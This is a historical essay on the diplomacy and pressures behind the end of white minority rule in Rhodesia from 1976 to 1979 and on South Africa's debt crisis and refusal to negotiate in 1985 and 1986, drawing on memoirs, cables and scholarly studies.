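Smith spent seven hours with Kissinger in Pretoria: four hours in the morning without Vorster and three in the evening at Vorster's residence. Vorster had already promised to "stand in as guarantor" for whatever Smith agreed to. Smith and his colleagues looked for alternatives and found none. By Smith's later account, Kissinger told them they could accept or reject the terms, and that the next offer would be worse.

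Smith told his cabinet on 21 September that the terms amounted to an ultimatum but were the best that Rhodesia could expect from the free world. On 24 September he announced them in a broadcast. They had five points:

1. Rhodesia agrees to majority rule within two years.
2. Its government meets African leaders at once to organise an interim government.
3. The interim government has a Council of State, half black and half white, which makes laws and supervises the drafting of a constitution. Under it is a Council of Ministers with a black majority and a black first minister.
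4. Britain and Rhodesia pass the necessary laws.
5. Sanctions and the guerrilla war both end when the interim government takes office.

The third point also gave the Council of State a white chairman and put white ministers in charge of defence and law and order. The Council of Ministers would decide by a two-thirds majority. Whites would keep control of the army and police for up to two years, along with half the votes on the body writing the constitution. Kissinger told Smith in the following days that the terms did not rule out a qualified franchise or giving whites the power to block laws in the new parliament, although Smith would have to secure these at a later conference.

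### What Vorster did and what he threatened

South Africa undoubtedly withdrew its police from Rhodesia in 1975. It also controlled Rhodesia's trade, but how Vorster used that control is less clear. Rhodesian freight piled up on South African railways during 1976, and deliveries of fuel and ammunition slowed. Rhodesian officials believed the delays were deliberate, while the South Africans blamed congestion. Some congestion was to be expected after Mozambique closed its border, so the delays alone do not prove that South Africa was applying pressure.

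Stronger evidence comes from the week of the Pretoria meeting. Miller writes that South Africa closed its border with Rhodesia while Smith was in Pretoria, when Rhodesia had less than twenty days' oil in stock. He also reports that Vorster took Smith aside and warned that South Africa would no longer support Rhodesia economically or militarily. Smith later wrote that "Vorster placed the proverbial pistol to our head". Ken Flower, the head of Rhodesian intelligence, recalled that political, economic and military arm-twisting had grown steadily more painful.

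Vorster denied putting pressure on Smith. He told American television viewers in November that he had only described the situation to Smith as he saw it. In January 1977 he read the South African parliament a telegram in which Smith had asked for a part in Kissinger's talks, and offered it as proof that Smith had not been forced to take part. But the telegram shows only that Smith wanted to put his case. NZPA-Reuter's *Vorster exhorting Smith to yield* reported at the time that Vorster was making every effort "short of economic blackmail" to persuade him.

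Both men had motives to slant their accounts. Vorster faced voters who would not forgive him for coercing fellow whites, and Smith had to explain to his own followers why he had reversed himself. The record of Smith's cabinet meeting, made two days after Pretoria, is milder than the memoirs. As Miller quotes it, Smith told ministers that South Africa had stressed the need to settle now, because otherwise the situation would deteriorate and Rhodesia might have to accept worse terms later. This was a forecast rather than a threat, but with the border closed and Rhodesia down to three weeks of oil, Vorster hardly needed to say what he could do.

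Crosland told the House of Commons that the causes included the collapse of Portuguese power, the growing guerrilla war and the slow damage from sanctions. He called Kissinger's intervention decisive, and it was, because Vorster went along with it. Each year of war worsened what Smith could expect if he refused a deal, and Vorster could worsen it within weeks.

### Why the Geneva Conference failed

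Britain called a conference to set up the interim government. It opened in Geneva on 28 October, chaired by Ivor Richard, Britain's ambassador to the UN. Smith faced four nationalist delegations, led by Nkomo, Robert Mugabe, Bishop Muzorewa and Ndabaningi Sithole. Nkomo and Mugabe had just formed the Patriotic Front. Five days after the opening, Ford lost the presidential election, which left Kissinger with less than three months in office.

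Kissinger had told Pik Botha beforehand that once parties have decided to settle, they have an interest in settling the details, but that until then every detail is insuperable. At Geneva, only Smith had agreed to the five points. Kissinger had reported to Ford on 20 September that he would now show the terms to "the blacks" and insist that they accept (Kissinger, 1976, *Telegram From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*). He gave Kaunda a copy of the terms the same day, as unofficial notes that he would disavow if anyone published them.

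Smith believed that he had a contract. He said in January 1977 that before his broadcast Kissinger had told him that Nyerere and Kaunda had agreed to the terms on behalf of the other presidents and the nationalists. He said Kissinger had also assured him that the United States would allow no new demands from the other side. Vorster, however, told his parliament that three matters were still open when Smith left Pretoria: the white chairman, the white security ministers and the two-thirds rule. He said Smith then received a message that he could include them in his speech "as a basis for settlement discussions". The protections that whites cared about most were therefore the last that Kissinger settled, in messages that did not involve the nationalists.

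Britain had never promised to deliver the five points. Its diplomats had told Kissinger while he was in Pretoria that they had serious doubts about the Council of State. Crosland told the Commons on 20 October that the five points could not be British pledges, because Britain had no power to impose them on the nationalists or the Frontline presidents. Smith rejected the charge that Kissinger had tricked him into his broadcast, perhaps because he could demand the September terms only if they had been a genuine agreement.

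The nationalists had good reason to refuse the five points. The guerrillas would have to stop fighting as soon as the interim government took office, while white ministers kept the army and police. If Smith then went back on his promise, the guerrillas would have to restart the war from a weaker position. This was the commitment problem again, with the whites as the side that would gain strength under the deal. Smith replied that no Rhodesian government could break such a promise, because its friends as well as its enemies would turn on it. On 12 September, Nyerere had proposed to Crosland the opposite order, in which Smith's government would go first and a provisional government with an African majority would then take power, end the war and prepare for elections.

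The nationalists did not expect to do badly without a deal either. George Bush, then director of the CIA, told congressional leaders on 28 September that force would end white control by 1978 at the latest. If the guerrilla leaders expected something similar, the five points offered them little more than they hoped to win by fighting. Smith's broadcast may have raised their hopes further by showing that he would give way under enough pressure.

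The delegates spent the first weeks of the conference discussing the date of independence. Smith suspected that once the date was fixed, the nationalists would stall until the country fell to them. Scarnecchia blames Richard for putting the date first, which encouraged everyone to posture. Discussing the date later might have helped, but it was harder to settle who would command the army until independence. The delegates then failed to agree on an interim government, and Britain adjourned the conference on 14 December.

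Richard then toured southern Africa with new proposals. The table compares them with the September terms, using Smith's description of both in his broadcast of 24 January 1977. Smith was arguing against the new proposals, and Crosland said their details were open to change.

| | Smith's terms, September 1976 | Richard's proposals, January 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the ministers | Council of State, half white, with a white chairman | British commissioner with a limited veto |
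| Ministers | Black majority, deciding by two-thirds | Two-thirds black, one-sixth from Smith's government, one-sixth whites named by Britain |
| Army and police | White ministers of defence and of law and order | Security council of Smith, the four nationalist leaders and three commanders, with the commissioner in the chair |

Smith rejected Richard's proposals on 24 January and said he would keep to the agreement he had made in Pretoria. Under Richard's plan, he would have immediately lost control of the security forces to a commissioner. Britain would not send troops to protect the commissioner and might withdraw him if the agreement broke down. Smith had feared much the same in 1966, when he turned down the HMS *Tiger* document.

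This time Vorster did not press Smith. On 28 January he told parliament that he was "not prepared to exert pressure", and that it was wrong in principle to use such power to force another person's hand. His incentives had changed since September. Kissinger and Ford were out of office, so the promised American veto no longer stood. Vorster had also guaranteed only that Smith would carry out the Pretoria terms, which Smith was offering to do. By keeping strictly to the terms Vorster had made him accept, Smith could refuse any further concessions without giving Vorster a grievance. Vorster also had no way to make the guerrillas accept those terms.

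But Smith could not easily withdraw the concession. He repeated in the January broadcast that his government accepted majority rule within two years, and the dispute was now over who would rule until then and which black leaders would take over. He invited black leaders inside Rhodesia to settle with him, but excluded anyone who supported the guerrillas. A week later Cyrus Vance, the new US secretary of state, warned that Washington would not support a settlement that left out the leaders of the nationalist movements.

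## Rhodesia, 1977 to 1979: the war and the settlement in London

When Smith rejected the British proposals in January 1977, the war was already spreading. *Zimbabwe (Rhodesia): Government*, an entry in UCDP, Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, gives 1976 as the first year the fighting reached the intensity of war. Until then, Mugabe's guerrillas had entered Rhodesia mainly through one province of Mozambique, but in 1977 and 1978 they spread along the whole eastern border.

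*Lessons for Contemporary Counterinsurgencies* (Hoffman, Taw and Arnold, 1991), a study for the US Army, describes how these guerrillas worked. Advance parties entered a district before the fighters, learned villagers' grievances and offered practical help. They also identified police informers and punished them brutally enough to deter others. The fighters then avoided the army where they could, mined roads serving white farms, and attacked road and rail links to South Africa. Nkomo's movement, which had Soviet arms and training, held most of its troops in reserve. It shot down two civilian airliners with missiles, in 1978 and 1979, killing 107 people.

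### What the war cost

By December 1979 the official count was 13,000 guerrillas inside the country, 10,000 of them Mugabe's. A correspondent for The Spectator (1979) thought the true number was nearer 25,000. The government could mobilise 45,000 to 50,000 men, but only 6,000 were regulars, and it could sustain full mobilisation only for a short period, such as an election campaign. Hoffman and colleagues put the ratio of government forces to guerrillas at about one to one, while the usual rule of thumb for defeating a guerrilla movement is ten to one.

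The whole war killed about 30,000 people. Hansard (1978) records the deaths published for the first seven months or so of that year, which a British minister gave to Parliament while warning that Britain could not verify them:

- 1,167 guerrillas
- 688 black civilians
- 134 members of the security forces
- 124 white civilians

On these figures, almost nine guerrillas died for every member of the security forces who did. But new recruits replaced them, and Hoffman and colleagues write that their numbers began to overwhelm the army. White civilians were nearly five times as likely to be killed as black civilians, because the white population was so small.

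The government had to call up older men. In January 1979 it told whites aged 50 to 59 that they would serve 42 days a year, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Two days earlier, 415 of the 1,500 white conscripts due to report had failed to appear, and only 300 of 1,544 black conscripts had turned up. More black volunteers could not solve the shortage. Most soldiers were already black, but most officers were white, so the supply of white men limited the size of the whole army.

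The CIA's August 1979 assessment, *Zimbabwe-Rhodesia*, put direct spending on the military, police and internal security at $400 million for the year to July 1979. This was 28 per cent of the budget, up from 17 per cent earlier in the decade. War-related spending by other ministries brought the share to nearly a third. White taxpayers had to buy government bonds worth 12.5 per cent of their income tax, and most Rhodesians did not expect to get the money back. In December 1978 guerrillas destroyed 15 to 20 days' supply of oil at a Salisbury depot. Cattle diseases, which the country had almost eradicated before the war, returned after guerrillas wrecked the dipping tanks. The diseases killed an estimated $80 million worth of cattle that year.

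Whites began to leave faster than others arrived. The CIA gives these figures:

| Period | Whites who left | Whites who arrived | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 10,500 | 12,425 | +1,925 |
| 1976 | 14,854 | 7,782 | −7,072 |
| 1977 | 16,638 | 5,730 | −10,908 |
| 1978 | 18,069 | 4,360 | −13,709 |
| January to May 1979 | 7,012 | 1,460 | −5,552 |

Rhodesia had a net loss of about 5 per cent of its white population in 1978. Another 20,000 to 30,000 whites had gone on "extended vacations" and might not return. Most emigrants were professional, clerical and technical workers, largely between 25 and 45, whom both the economy and the army needed.

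Rhodesia gained more whites than it lost in every year from 1967 to 1975, and net losses began in 1976, as the war spread. This timing counts against Brownell's view that demography did more than the war to bring down the settler state.

The costs also reinforced one another. CIA analysts thought Rhodesia could afford the war as long as South Africa kept paying and whites did not leave en masse. But a larger war effort would lower living standards, which could drive out more of the whites Smith needed to sustain it. If white officers and technicians left in large numbers, the security forces would almost certainly disintegrate.

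### Smith's settlement with black leaders inside Rhodesia

On 3 March 1978 Smith signed an agreement with Bishop Muzorewa, Ndabaningi Sithole and Chief Jeremiah Chirau. It led to the country's first election in which every adult could vote, in April 1979, and on 1 June Muzorewa became prime minister of a state renamed Zimbabwe Rhodesia. *The Lancaster House Conference of 1979* puts the African turnout at 44 per cent or more. But the agreement left out the Patriotic Front, which was doing the fighting, so Muzorewa could not deliver a ceasefire. Whites still commanded the army, and the Frontline States saw him as Smith's puppet. No country recognised his government, and sanctions continued. Smith had given up the premiership and accepted a black prime minister, two of the most valuable concessions he could offer, without getting peace or recognition. He also now needed Muzorewa's consent to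 any further deal.

### A stalemate or a slow defeat

Some accounts hold that Rhodesia was winning the war and lost only politically. *Rhodesian Bush War 1965–80* (Study of Internal Conflict, 2023), a US defence study, contrasts the army's military success with an untenable political situation. Rhodesia's raids give this view some support. A South African diplomat reported in March 1979 that 17 air strikes on Zambia and Mozambique since mid-1976 had destroyed at least 50 camps and killed 3,000 to 4,000 people. The CIA thought the armed forces were still more than a match for the guerrillas, who had not established any "liberated areas". It also found that morale was high among white soldiers, partly because they expected some countries to recognise the new government.

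Members of that government were less confident. In August 1979 the minister David Smith told South African officials, "We are not winning the war, we have to win politically." He said morale among the fighting troops was very low and "the will to fight is withering away". *The Big Gamble* (Scarnecchia, 2023) quotes these remarks from the South African notes of the meeting. The CIA's report was also dated August 1979 but relied mainly on information from the first half of the year. Early in August, at a Commonwealth summit in Lusaka, Britain had declined to recognise Muzorewa's government. David Smith said the news had shattered white morale, which suggests that hope of recognition had sustained it.

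Hoffman and colleagues, who interviewed former Rhodesian officers including General Peter Walls, the last commander of the country's forces, conclude that Rhodesia lost the war, although its tactical successes gained time and kept the guerrillas from outright victory. Preston (2004), in *Stalemate and the Termination of Civil War*, finds that the two sides were roughly equal militarily in 1979 but rejects the word "stalemate" because both still expected to win. He attributes the settlement to changes within each side and pressure from their foreign backers.

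For the whites, "slow defeat" fits the evidence better than "stalemate". The army could still win battles in late 1979, but the guerrillas were growing in number while the white population shrank and the war took more of the budget. The guerrillas had reason to expect their position to keep improving, so the fighters were not in a mutually hurting stalemate. The governments that housed or paid for the two armies were closer to one, because the war was hurting them badly and neither army looked likely to finish it soon.

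### Britain's offer to Salisbury

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had won the British election of May 1979, and many in the party wanted to recognise Muzorewa's government. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, later said that almost every government except South Africa's opposed recognition, and that the Commonwealth might have broken up over it. Nigeria applied economic pressure by nationalising oil production. At Lusaka, Britain agreed to keep sanctions for the time being and to call a conference of all the parties, which opened at Lancaster House in London on 10 September.

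History of Government's *The Lancaster House Agreement forty years on* (2019), by the British government's historians, calls this a high-risk strategy. Britain gave up the joint approach it had followed with the United States since 1977 and took sole responsibility as the colonial power. But this also gave Carrington more freedom in using Britain's main offer, legal independence. British recognition would make it much easier for other countries to lift sanctions. The CIA estimated that if middlemen took a fifth of the value of Rhodesia's trade, sanctions cost the country $300–350 million a year, nearly as much as it spent directly on the war.

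In return, Britain asked for a new constitution and new elections, with a British governor in charge until the elections were over. Muzorewa would have to give up the office he had just won. Smith had refused to put his forces under a British governor in 1966 or a British commissioner in January 1977, but this time he was only one member of Muzorewa's delegation. White reports that the delegation accepted the constitution by early October, with Smith casting the only vote against. She finds that guaranteed pensions mattered more to most white Rhodesians than permanent reserved seats in parliament.

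The delegation also had good reason to accept Britain's terms before the Patriotic Front did. If the Front then walked out, Britain might recognise Muzorewa after all, and the delegation might never have to carry out the whole bargain. Hubbard, in a history of the talks, writes that Muzorewa stalled over handing power to a governor in the hope that the Front would leave. Pik Botha, by then South Africa's foreign minister, had made the same calculation in August. According to the notes that Scarnecchia quotes, he said, "Mugabe/Nkomo shoot conference down we have made it."

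### Carrington's threat to the Patriotic Front

Carrington took the constitution first, then the transition to elections, then the ceasefire, and would not open one subject until the parties had settled the previous one. He secured Salisbury's agreement on the constitution and the transition before the Patriotic Front had agreed. If the Front then refused, he could threaten to go ahead with Muzorewa alone, an option that became known as the "second-class solution".

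He first used the threat over land. On 11 October Mugabe and Nkomo accepted most of the draft constitution but objected to clauses that protected white farms and pensions. They did not want a new government to start out owing white farmers large sums for land. Nkomo had publicly suggested that £55 million would be enough for land reform, while Mugabe spoke of a debt of £500 million. Carrington offered help with land settlement but would not name a sum. The American ambassador, Kingman Brewster, told the two men that Washington could not commit itself to a land fund or to anything that looked like buying out whites.

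Carrington had his own reason not to give way on land. Mervyn Brown, a British diplomat who had long worked on Rhodesia, warned him on 15 October that allowing a government to take land without compensation would rally almost all white opinion behind Smith. Carrington gave the Patriotic Front a deadline and began to meet Muzorewa without the Front. Mugabe told Brewster that this had "wrecked our confidence in Carrington". Within days the Front accepted the constitution, having received only general promises of aid for land.

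The same thing happened in November over the transition. The Front wanted about six months between the ceasefire and the election, because its leaders had been abroad for years and had organised for war rather than campaigning. It also wanted to help run the administration and police until the vote. On 12 November the House of Commons passed the Southern Rhodesia Bill by 296 votes to 229. Business Weekly's *Cease-fires are hard to agree* explains that the bill showed Britain would act without the Front if necessary. The next day Carrington said that no party that refused to face an election could keep Rhodesia in a state of illegality.

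On 15 November the Front accepted the transition, after Carrington had extended the campaign from the four to six weeks he first proposed to about two months. The existing police would keep order under a British governor, and the Front would have no share in running the country before the vote. But having a British governor partly addressed the commitment problem that had helped to wreck the Geneva talks in 1976, when the guerrillas would have had to stop fighting while Smith's ministers controlled the army. Under the 1979 plan they had to trust a British government that did not want to stay in Rhodesia.

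Historians disagree about whether Carrington would have carried out his threat. White believes he was bluffing. She finds that on 10 October he assured the Americans that he would not make a separate deal, and that he knew the Front could not really leave. Jeffrey Davidow, an American diplomat at the talks, wrote that the British had bugged the Front's hotel rooms. Scarnecchia thinks Carrington was willing to let the talks fail, as long as Mugabe took the blame. In late November, when Thatcher heard that Mugabe's side was refusing a ceasefire arrangement, she told Carrington she was "not displeased", because it put the Front in the wrong.

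Both may be right, since Carrington could prefer a full settlement and still be ready for the talks to break down. A separate deal was a poor second choice for Britain because it would have brought a war Britain could not stop and a quarrel with most of the Commonwealth. But the Front would then have faced a recognised enemy with access to arms and trade, and it could not be sure that Carrington was bluffing.

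### South African money

Muzorewa's government depended on South Africa even more than Smith had in 1976, when Vorster put pressure on him. South African grants paid for about half of its direct defence spending. According to a South African strategy paper of 10 August 1979, this help was largely what had kept Salisbury from giving in. Pretoria wanted Muzorewa to survive and sanctions to end. It cared less about recognition, since an unrecognised state would stay dependent on South Africa.

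By November the war had become very expensive. Pik Botha told the West German vice-chancellor that South Africa was supplying credits of 30 to 40 million rand a month. During the conference the Rhodesian delegation asked for R1,000 million to fight for another year, more than twice that rate. Onslow's *Interview with Mr RF ‘Pik’ Botha* records Botha's 2008 account that he telephoned the prime minister, P. W. Botha, who called a special cabinet meeting, where the cabinet refused the request. By this account, South Africa would not go on funding the war whatever happened in London, and the refusal helped to bring about the final decision to sign.

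Botha was recalling events almost thirty years later and gave himself a leading part. But his complaint about the cost dates from the time, and the refusal would have sharply reduced what Muzorewa and the whites could expect if the talks failed. *Study of Internal Conflict* makes a stronger claim, that South Africa forced Rhodesia into the talks by enforcing sanctions and cutting off its fuel. That is hard to reconcile with the credits still flowing in late November. South Africa seems to have applied pressure in 1979 by refusing to pay for a bigger war rather than by imposing a blockade.

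South Africa was also ambivalent about a settlement. American diplomats reported in November that it had begun to doubt Muzorewa's chances in an election and would be delighted if the talks collapsed. It wanted a friendly government in Salisbury but was unwilling to do all that might be needed to keep one there.

### Mozambique and Zambia

The Patriotic Front's threat to go back to war depended on keeping its bases. In early September, at a summit of non-aligned countries in Havana, President Machel of Mozambique told Mugabe and Nkomo to go to London and negotiate, and said Mozambique would support whoever won the elections. White describes the October deadlock using Stephen Stedman's interviews with members of Nkomo's delegation. Josiah Tongogara, Mugabe's military commander, arrived from Maputo with the message that the Front would lose its bases if it walked out. Nkomo's men already knew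 this from Zambia.

Both host countries had suffered badly from the war. Together they housed over 130,000 refugees, and Rhodesian raids were reaching the outskirts of Lusaka. Zambia was short of grain after a drought and had resumed sending goods by rail through Rhodesia, even though it was sheltering guerrillas who were fighting the Rhodesian government. President Kaunda wanted the refugees to go home to vote. Rhodesian raids did little to stop guerrillas from crossing the border, but they could help to bring a settlement without winning the war because they made it harder for the host countries to keep sheltering the guerrillas.

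The guerrillas could not easily use their communist backers to bypass the governments hosting them. Cuba refused a request for pilots to defend the camps. Soviet diplomats in Maputo complained about the feud between Mugabe and Nkomo, and a British report said that Moscow wanted to avoid "another Angola", if only because of the expense. In September the American diplomat Frank Wisner reported that Nkomo felt time was running out for himself and his movement, partly because Kaunda was under so much pressure.

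President Nyerere of Tanzania, who chaired the Frontline States, also pushed the Front towards a settlement but bargained harder on its behalf. He told the British that land was "not a constitutional issue at all" and tried to persuade the Front to accept a modest sum. SARDC's *21 December 1979* adds that he advised the Front's leaders to deal with land once they were in government. He also attacked Carrington's ultimatums and held out for a six-month transition until at least mid-November. Yet that month he warned Mugabe and Nkomo not to leave him "dangling in the breeze again". The Frontline presidents would argue with Britain over the terms, but they would not support a return to war just because the terms were imperfect.

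### The agreement

The parties signed the settlement on 21 December 1979. It reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites for seven years and protected their property, with a ten-year guarantee for commercial farmland.

Both sides signed partly because of outside pressure and partly because each expected to do well in the election, which let them settle without first agreeing on who would rule. David Smith had said in August that Muzorewa would win if the country voted the next day, and Pik Botha recalled that Muzorewa and Ian Smith both still expected Muzorewa to win during the campaign. The Patriotic Front claimed the support of 80 per cent of the population.

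Mugabe and Nkomo ran separately in February 1980. Mugabe won and became prime minister when Zimbabwe gained its independence on 18 April.

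## South Africa, 1985 to 1986: the debt crisis and the refusal to negotiate

After Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, South Africa's whites were the last settler minority governing an African country. P. W. Botha, prime minister from 1978 and president from 1984, tried to strengthen their position by bringing in allies. His 1984 constitution gave Indians and people of mixed descent their own chambers of Parliament but gave Black South Africans none. Its rules prevented the new chambers from outvoting the majority party in the white chamber. Giliomee (2008), in *Great expectations*, calls this "sharing power without losing control".

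They got elected town councils instead. Few township residents owned property, so the councils could raise little from property taxes, and they put up rents and electricity charges. In September 1984 riots broke out in the Vaal Triangle, south of Johannesburg, and spread across the country. The United Democratic Front (UDF) led the protests. Du Preez's *Explaining the Miracle* describes it as an alliance of over five hundred civic, labour and religious groups that shared the ANC's basic programme. Botha sent in the army, and on 20 July 1985 he declared a state of emergency in 38 of the country's 254 magisterial districts. Two days later Oliver Tambo, the ANC's president in exile, called on the masses to make South Africa ungovernable.

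The protesters could not defeat the army, but the unrest alarmed the foreign banks that had lent South Africa money.

### Short loans and a falling currency

Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, gives Reserve Bank figures for the country's foreign debt:

| Year | Debt in US dollars | Debt in rand | Debt as a share of GDP | Share due within a year |
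|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 16.9 billion | 12.6 billion | 20% | 49% |
| 1984 | 24.3 billion | 48.2 billion | 46% | 68% |
| 1985 | 23.5 billion | 60.1 billion | 50% | 72% |

Loans became shorter partly because Mexico's default in 1982 and South Africa's uncertain political future had made lenders nervous. Nobody published short loans between banks, so American banks could also keep lending without attracting the attention of anti-apartheid campaigners. South African banks wanted these loans because interest rates at home were high. In August 1984 the Reserve Bank pushed the prime rate up to 25 per cent. A Johannesburg bank could borrow dollars in New York for a few months, change them into rand and lend them to a local customer for years at a much higher rate.

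This worked only if the New York bank kept renewing the loan and the rand kept its value. Gold earned about half of South Africa's foreign income, and as its price fell far below the 1980 peak of $850 an ounce, the rand fell too. According to Rothchild (1987), in *From Exhortation to Strategy*, a rand bought $1.28 in 1980 but only 35 cents by late August 1985. Repaying a million dollars therefore took R2.9 million, up from R0.8 million in 1980.

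Money was leaving South Africa before the emergency. According to a press report, *Banks squeeze South Africa*, the Reserve Bank's governor, Gerhard de Kock, disclosed that R5.6 billion of short-term capital had left in the 18 months to June 1985. On 31 July Chase Manhattan, one of the main American lenders, decided to stop renewing its loans. Giliomee writes that the bank kept this quiet until after Botha's speech of 15 August. But *Bank opts out, rand falls* (The Press, 1985), published on 3 August, reports that the news had cut the rand by 11.5 per cent within a few hours.

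Other American banks followed during August. They could leave quickly because 85 per cent of their South African loans were short-term, compared with 57 per cent of British banks' loans and 31 per cent of German banks'. Each bank also had reason to hurry, because if it renewed its loans while others collected theirs, the borrowers might run out of dollars before repaying it.

### The Rubicon speech

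On 2 August Botha's ministers met near Pretoria and discussed a package of reforms. The constitutional affairs minister, Chris Heunis, wanted black leaders in the cabinet while negotiations on a new constitution went ahead. Botha said little, and many of those present thought he had agreed. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, then flew to Europe and told American, British and German officials to expect major changes, but added that the president had not yet decided.

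The president rejected the drafts that Heunis and Pik Botha had prepared. On 15 August he addressed a National Party congress in Durban, and more than 200 million people watched on television. He said that black people who refused homeland independence would remain South African citizens, and indicated that he would end the controls on their movement to the cities. But he ruled out majority rule and even a separate black chamber of Parliament, and he refused to release Nelson Mandela unconditionally. He warned foreign critics, "Don't push us too far", and declared that South Africa had crossed the Rubicon, meaning that it could not turn back.

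Giliomee interviewed many of the surviving participants and found no agreed explanation for P.W. Botha's change of course. Several ministers thought Pik Botha's promises abroad had angered him. P.W. Botha's private secretary denied this and remembered him saying that he would not let the American diplomat Chester Crocker dictate his speech. A newspaper had also predicted on 10 August that he would offer blacks a form of power-sharing. His party had split in 1982 over his use of that term for a much smaller concession, chambers for Indians and people of mixed descent. Giliomee thinks Botha may have felt trapped by his reformist advisers and wanted to reassert control.

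At other party congresses over the following weeks, Botha announced much of the package, including a common citizenship and black representation at the highest level of government. He also offered to talk to the ANC if it gave up violence and broke with the Communist Party. These were large changes in National Party policy, but he got little credit for them abroad.

### The debt standstill

The rand fell by 20 per cent on the morning after the speech. On 27 August the government closed the stock exchange and the foreign exchange market. De Kock flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but got none. At the start of September the government suspended repayments on about $10 billion of short-term debt. It also required foreign investors who sold South African assets to take their money out through a separate "financial rand", which was worth much less than the ordinary one.

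De Kock later joked that the speech had cost the country a few million rand a word. The speech did make the panic worse, but Chase had decided to leave two weeks earlier, and the debts due within a year far exceeded the country's reserves. Giliomee himself doubts that a better speech would have removed lenders' worries about the economy.

The standstill also gave South Africa some leverage over the banks, which now needed its cooperation to get their money back. An interim agreement in early 1986 required the government to repay only 5 per cent of the frozen debt, about $500 million, over the first year or so. That summer its ambassador in London threatened to abandon the agreement if Western governments imposed sanctions.

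The banks had leverage too, but they used it cautiously. Archbishop Desmond Tutu and other church leaders asked them to refuse new terms until the government made fundamental reforms. The banks said only that reforms should satisfy Western public opinion, and would not define them. Botha promised several reforms in January 1986 and lifted the partial state of emergency in March, shortly before the final talks on the interim agreement. In June, with the agreement in place, he declared a new, nationwide emergency.

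### Why the crisis limited growth

South Africa imported much of its machinery, oil and chemicals, so a growing economy needed more foreign currency. Before 1985, foreign loans and investment usually covered the gap between imports and exports. Afterwards, the country had to send more money abroad in repayments, dividends and withdrawn investments than it received in new funds. A country that earns $100 from exports can buy $110 worth of imports if foreigners bring in $10 of capital, but only $90 worth if it has to send $10 out.

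*Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, Coulibaly's study for the US Federal Reserve, reports that South Africa had net capital inflows averaging 2.2 per cent of GDP a year between 1970 and 1985, then net outflows of about 2 per cent a year from 1985 to 1993.

The government therefore had to stop each recovery before imports used up its reserves. When the economy picked up in 1987, imports rose. In the first seven months of 1988, the country lost 28 per cent of its gold and foreign currency reserves. The Reserve Bank raised interest rates and restricted credit. After the Sharpeville shootings of 1960, by contrast, American loans had restored confidence and helped start a decade of rapid growth.

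Barend du Plessis, the finance minister, recalled that, according to the government's economic model, the economy could grow by at most about 2 per cent a year once the country had to export capital. Mostert, in *There was no alternative to negotiations*, quotes him as adding that this was less than population growth. At that rate the average South African would get poorer each year, and the government would struggle to pay for the schools and houses it hoped would calm the townships. De Kock gave the same growth ceiling in public in 1989.

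### The Eminent Persons Group

While the banks were settling their terms, the Commonwealth tried to start political negotiations. It sent an Eminent Persons Group led by Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and Olusegun Obasanjo, a former Nigerian head of state. The Group met ministers, the ANC in exile and Mandela in prison. In March 1986 it gave the government a "possible negotiating concept", a set of steps that both sides would announce at the same time. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation reproduces them:

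- The government would take the army out of the townships, allow freedom of assembly and suspend detention without trial.
- It would release Mandela and other political prisoners.
- It would lift the bans on the ANC and the smaller Pan Africanist Congress, and permit normal political activity.
- The ANC and others would suspend violence and enter negotiations.

The concept left the future constitution open. Botha would have had to accept the ANC as a negotiating partner, but not majority rule.

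Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and Botha's most useful foreign ally, urged him to take it seriously. In a letter of 20 March, Thatcher (1986) told him that no other approach had a remotely comparable chance of success, and that she could hold off Commonwealth demands for sanctions only if he gave a constructive answer. In his reply, Botha (1986) welcomed the idea that his opponents should match his concessions, but accused the ANC of wanting a one-party state and the nationalisation of private property.

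The two sides disagreed most clearly over the word "suspend". The government wanted the ANC to give up violence for good. Pik Botha, in *Foreign Minister Botha letter to co-Chairmen of the Commonwealth Eminent Persons Group*, rejected a halt that would last only as long as the talks. Fraser and Obasanjo, quoted in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Co-Chairmen of the Commonwealth Eminent Persons Group*, replied that they found the objection difficult to understand. They also thought it unrealistic to expect less violence before the government had acted.

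This was a commitment problem for both sides. If the ANC renounced violence permanently, it would give up its main source of leverage before the talks began, and Botha could ban it again if they failed. If the ANC only suspended violence, it could go back to fighting after Botha had released its leaders and let it organise openly. The Group tried to reduce the risk by having both sides move together, but it could not punish either side for breaking its word.

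Pik Botha also wrote in his letter that his government was "not interested in negotiation about a transfer of power". The ANC wanted a transfer of power, so better wording on violence would probably not have been enough.

On 19 May 1986 South African forces raided what the government said were ANC targets in Botswana, Zambia and Zimbabwe, all members of the Commonwealth. The Group then gave up its mission. It is unclear whether Botha meant the raids to end the mission, since his government said afterwards that it would welcome further discussions. On 1 June Thatcher (1986) wrote to Botha again, warning that the ANC would rejoice if the initiative broke down. In its report, published that month, the Group concluded that the government was not yet ready to negotiate except on its own terms. It warned that external pressure might be the last chance to avert "the worst bloodbath since the Second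 World War", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pressure on South Africa Urged to Avert Bloodbath*.

Thatcher and the West German government still wanted to avoid sanctions, so the European Community sent the British foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, to South Africa in July. He asked Botha to end the emergency, free political detainees and let black parties operate. The Community threatened to ban imports of South African coal, iron, steel and gold coins if he refused, but Botha rejected all three requests.

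### Sanctions by governments, banks and firms

In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The Act banned new American investment in South Africa and most new loans, ended South African airlines' landing rights, and restricted imports of coal, uranium, iron and steel. Its demands, listed in Hamill's *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)*, included an end to the emergency, the release of political prisoners, a timetable for repealing apartheid laws, and negotiations with representatives of all groups. These gave Pretoria a rough idea of what it would have to do to get sanctions lifted. Commonwealth countries other than Britain had already agreed on import bans in August, and the European Community had adopted milder measures in September.

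These laws came more than a year after the banks had stopped lending, so they cannot have caused the debt crisis. The banks acted mainly because they doubted they would be repaid. A Chase executive later said the bank had judged the risk too high and had not been trying to bring about change in South Africa. But American banks had also faced years of pressure from churches and students, and Hirsch thinks it significant that they left first.

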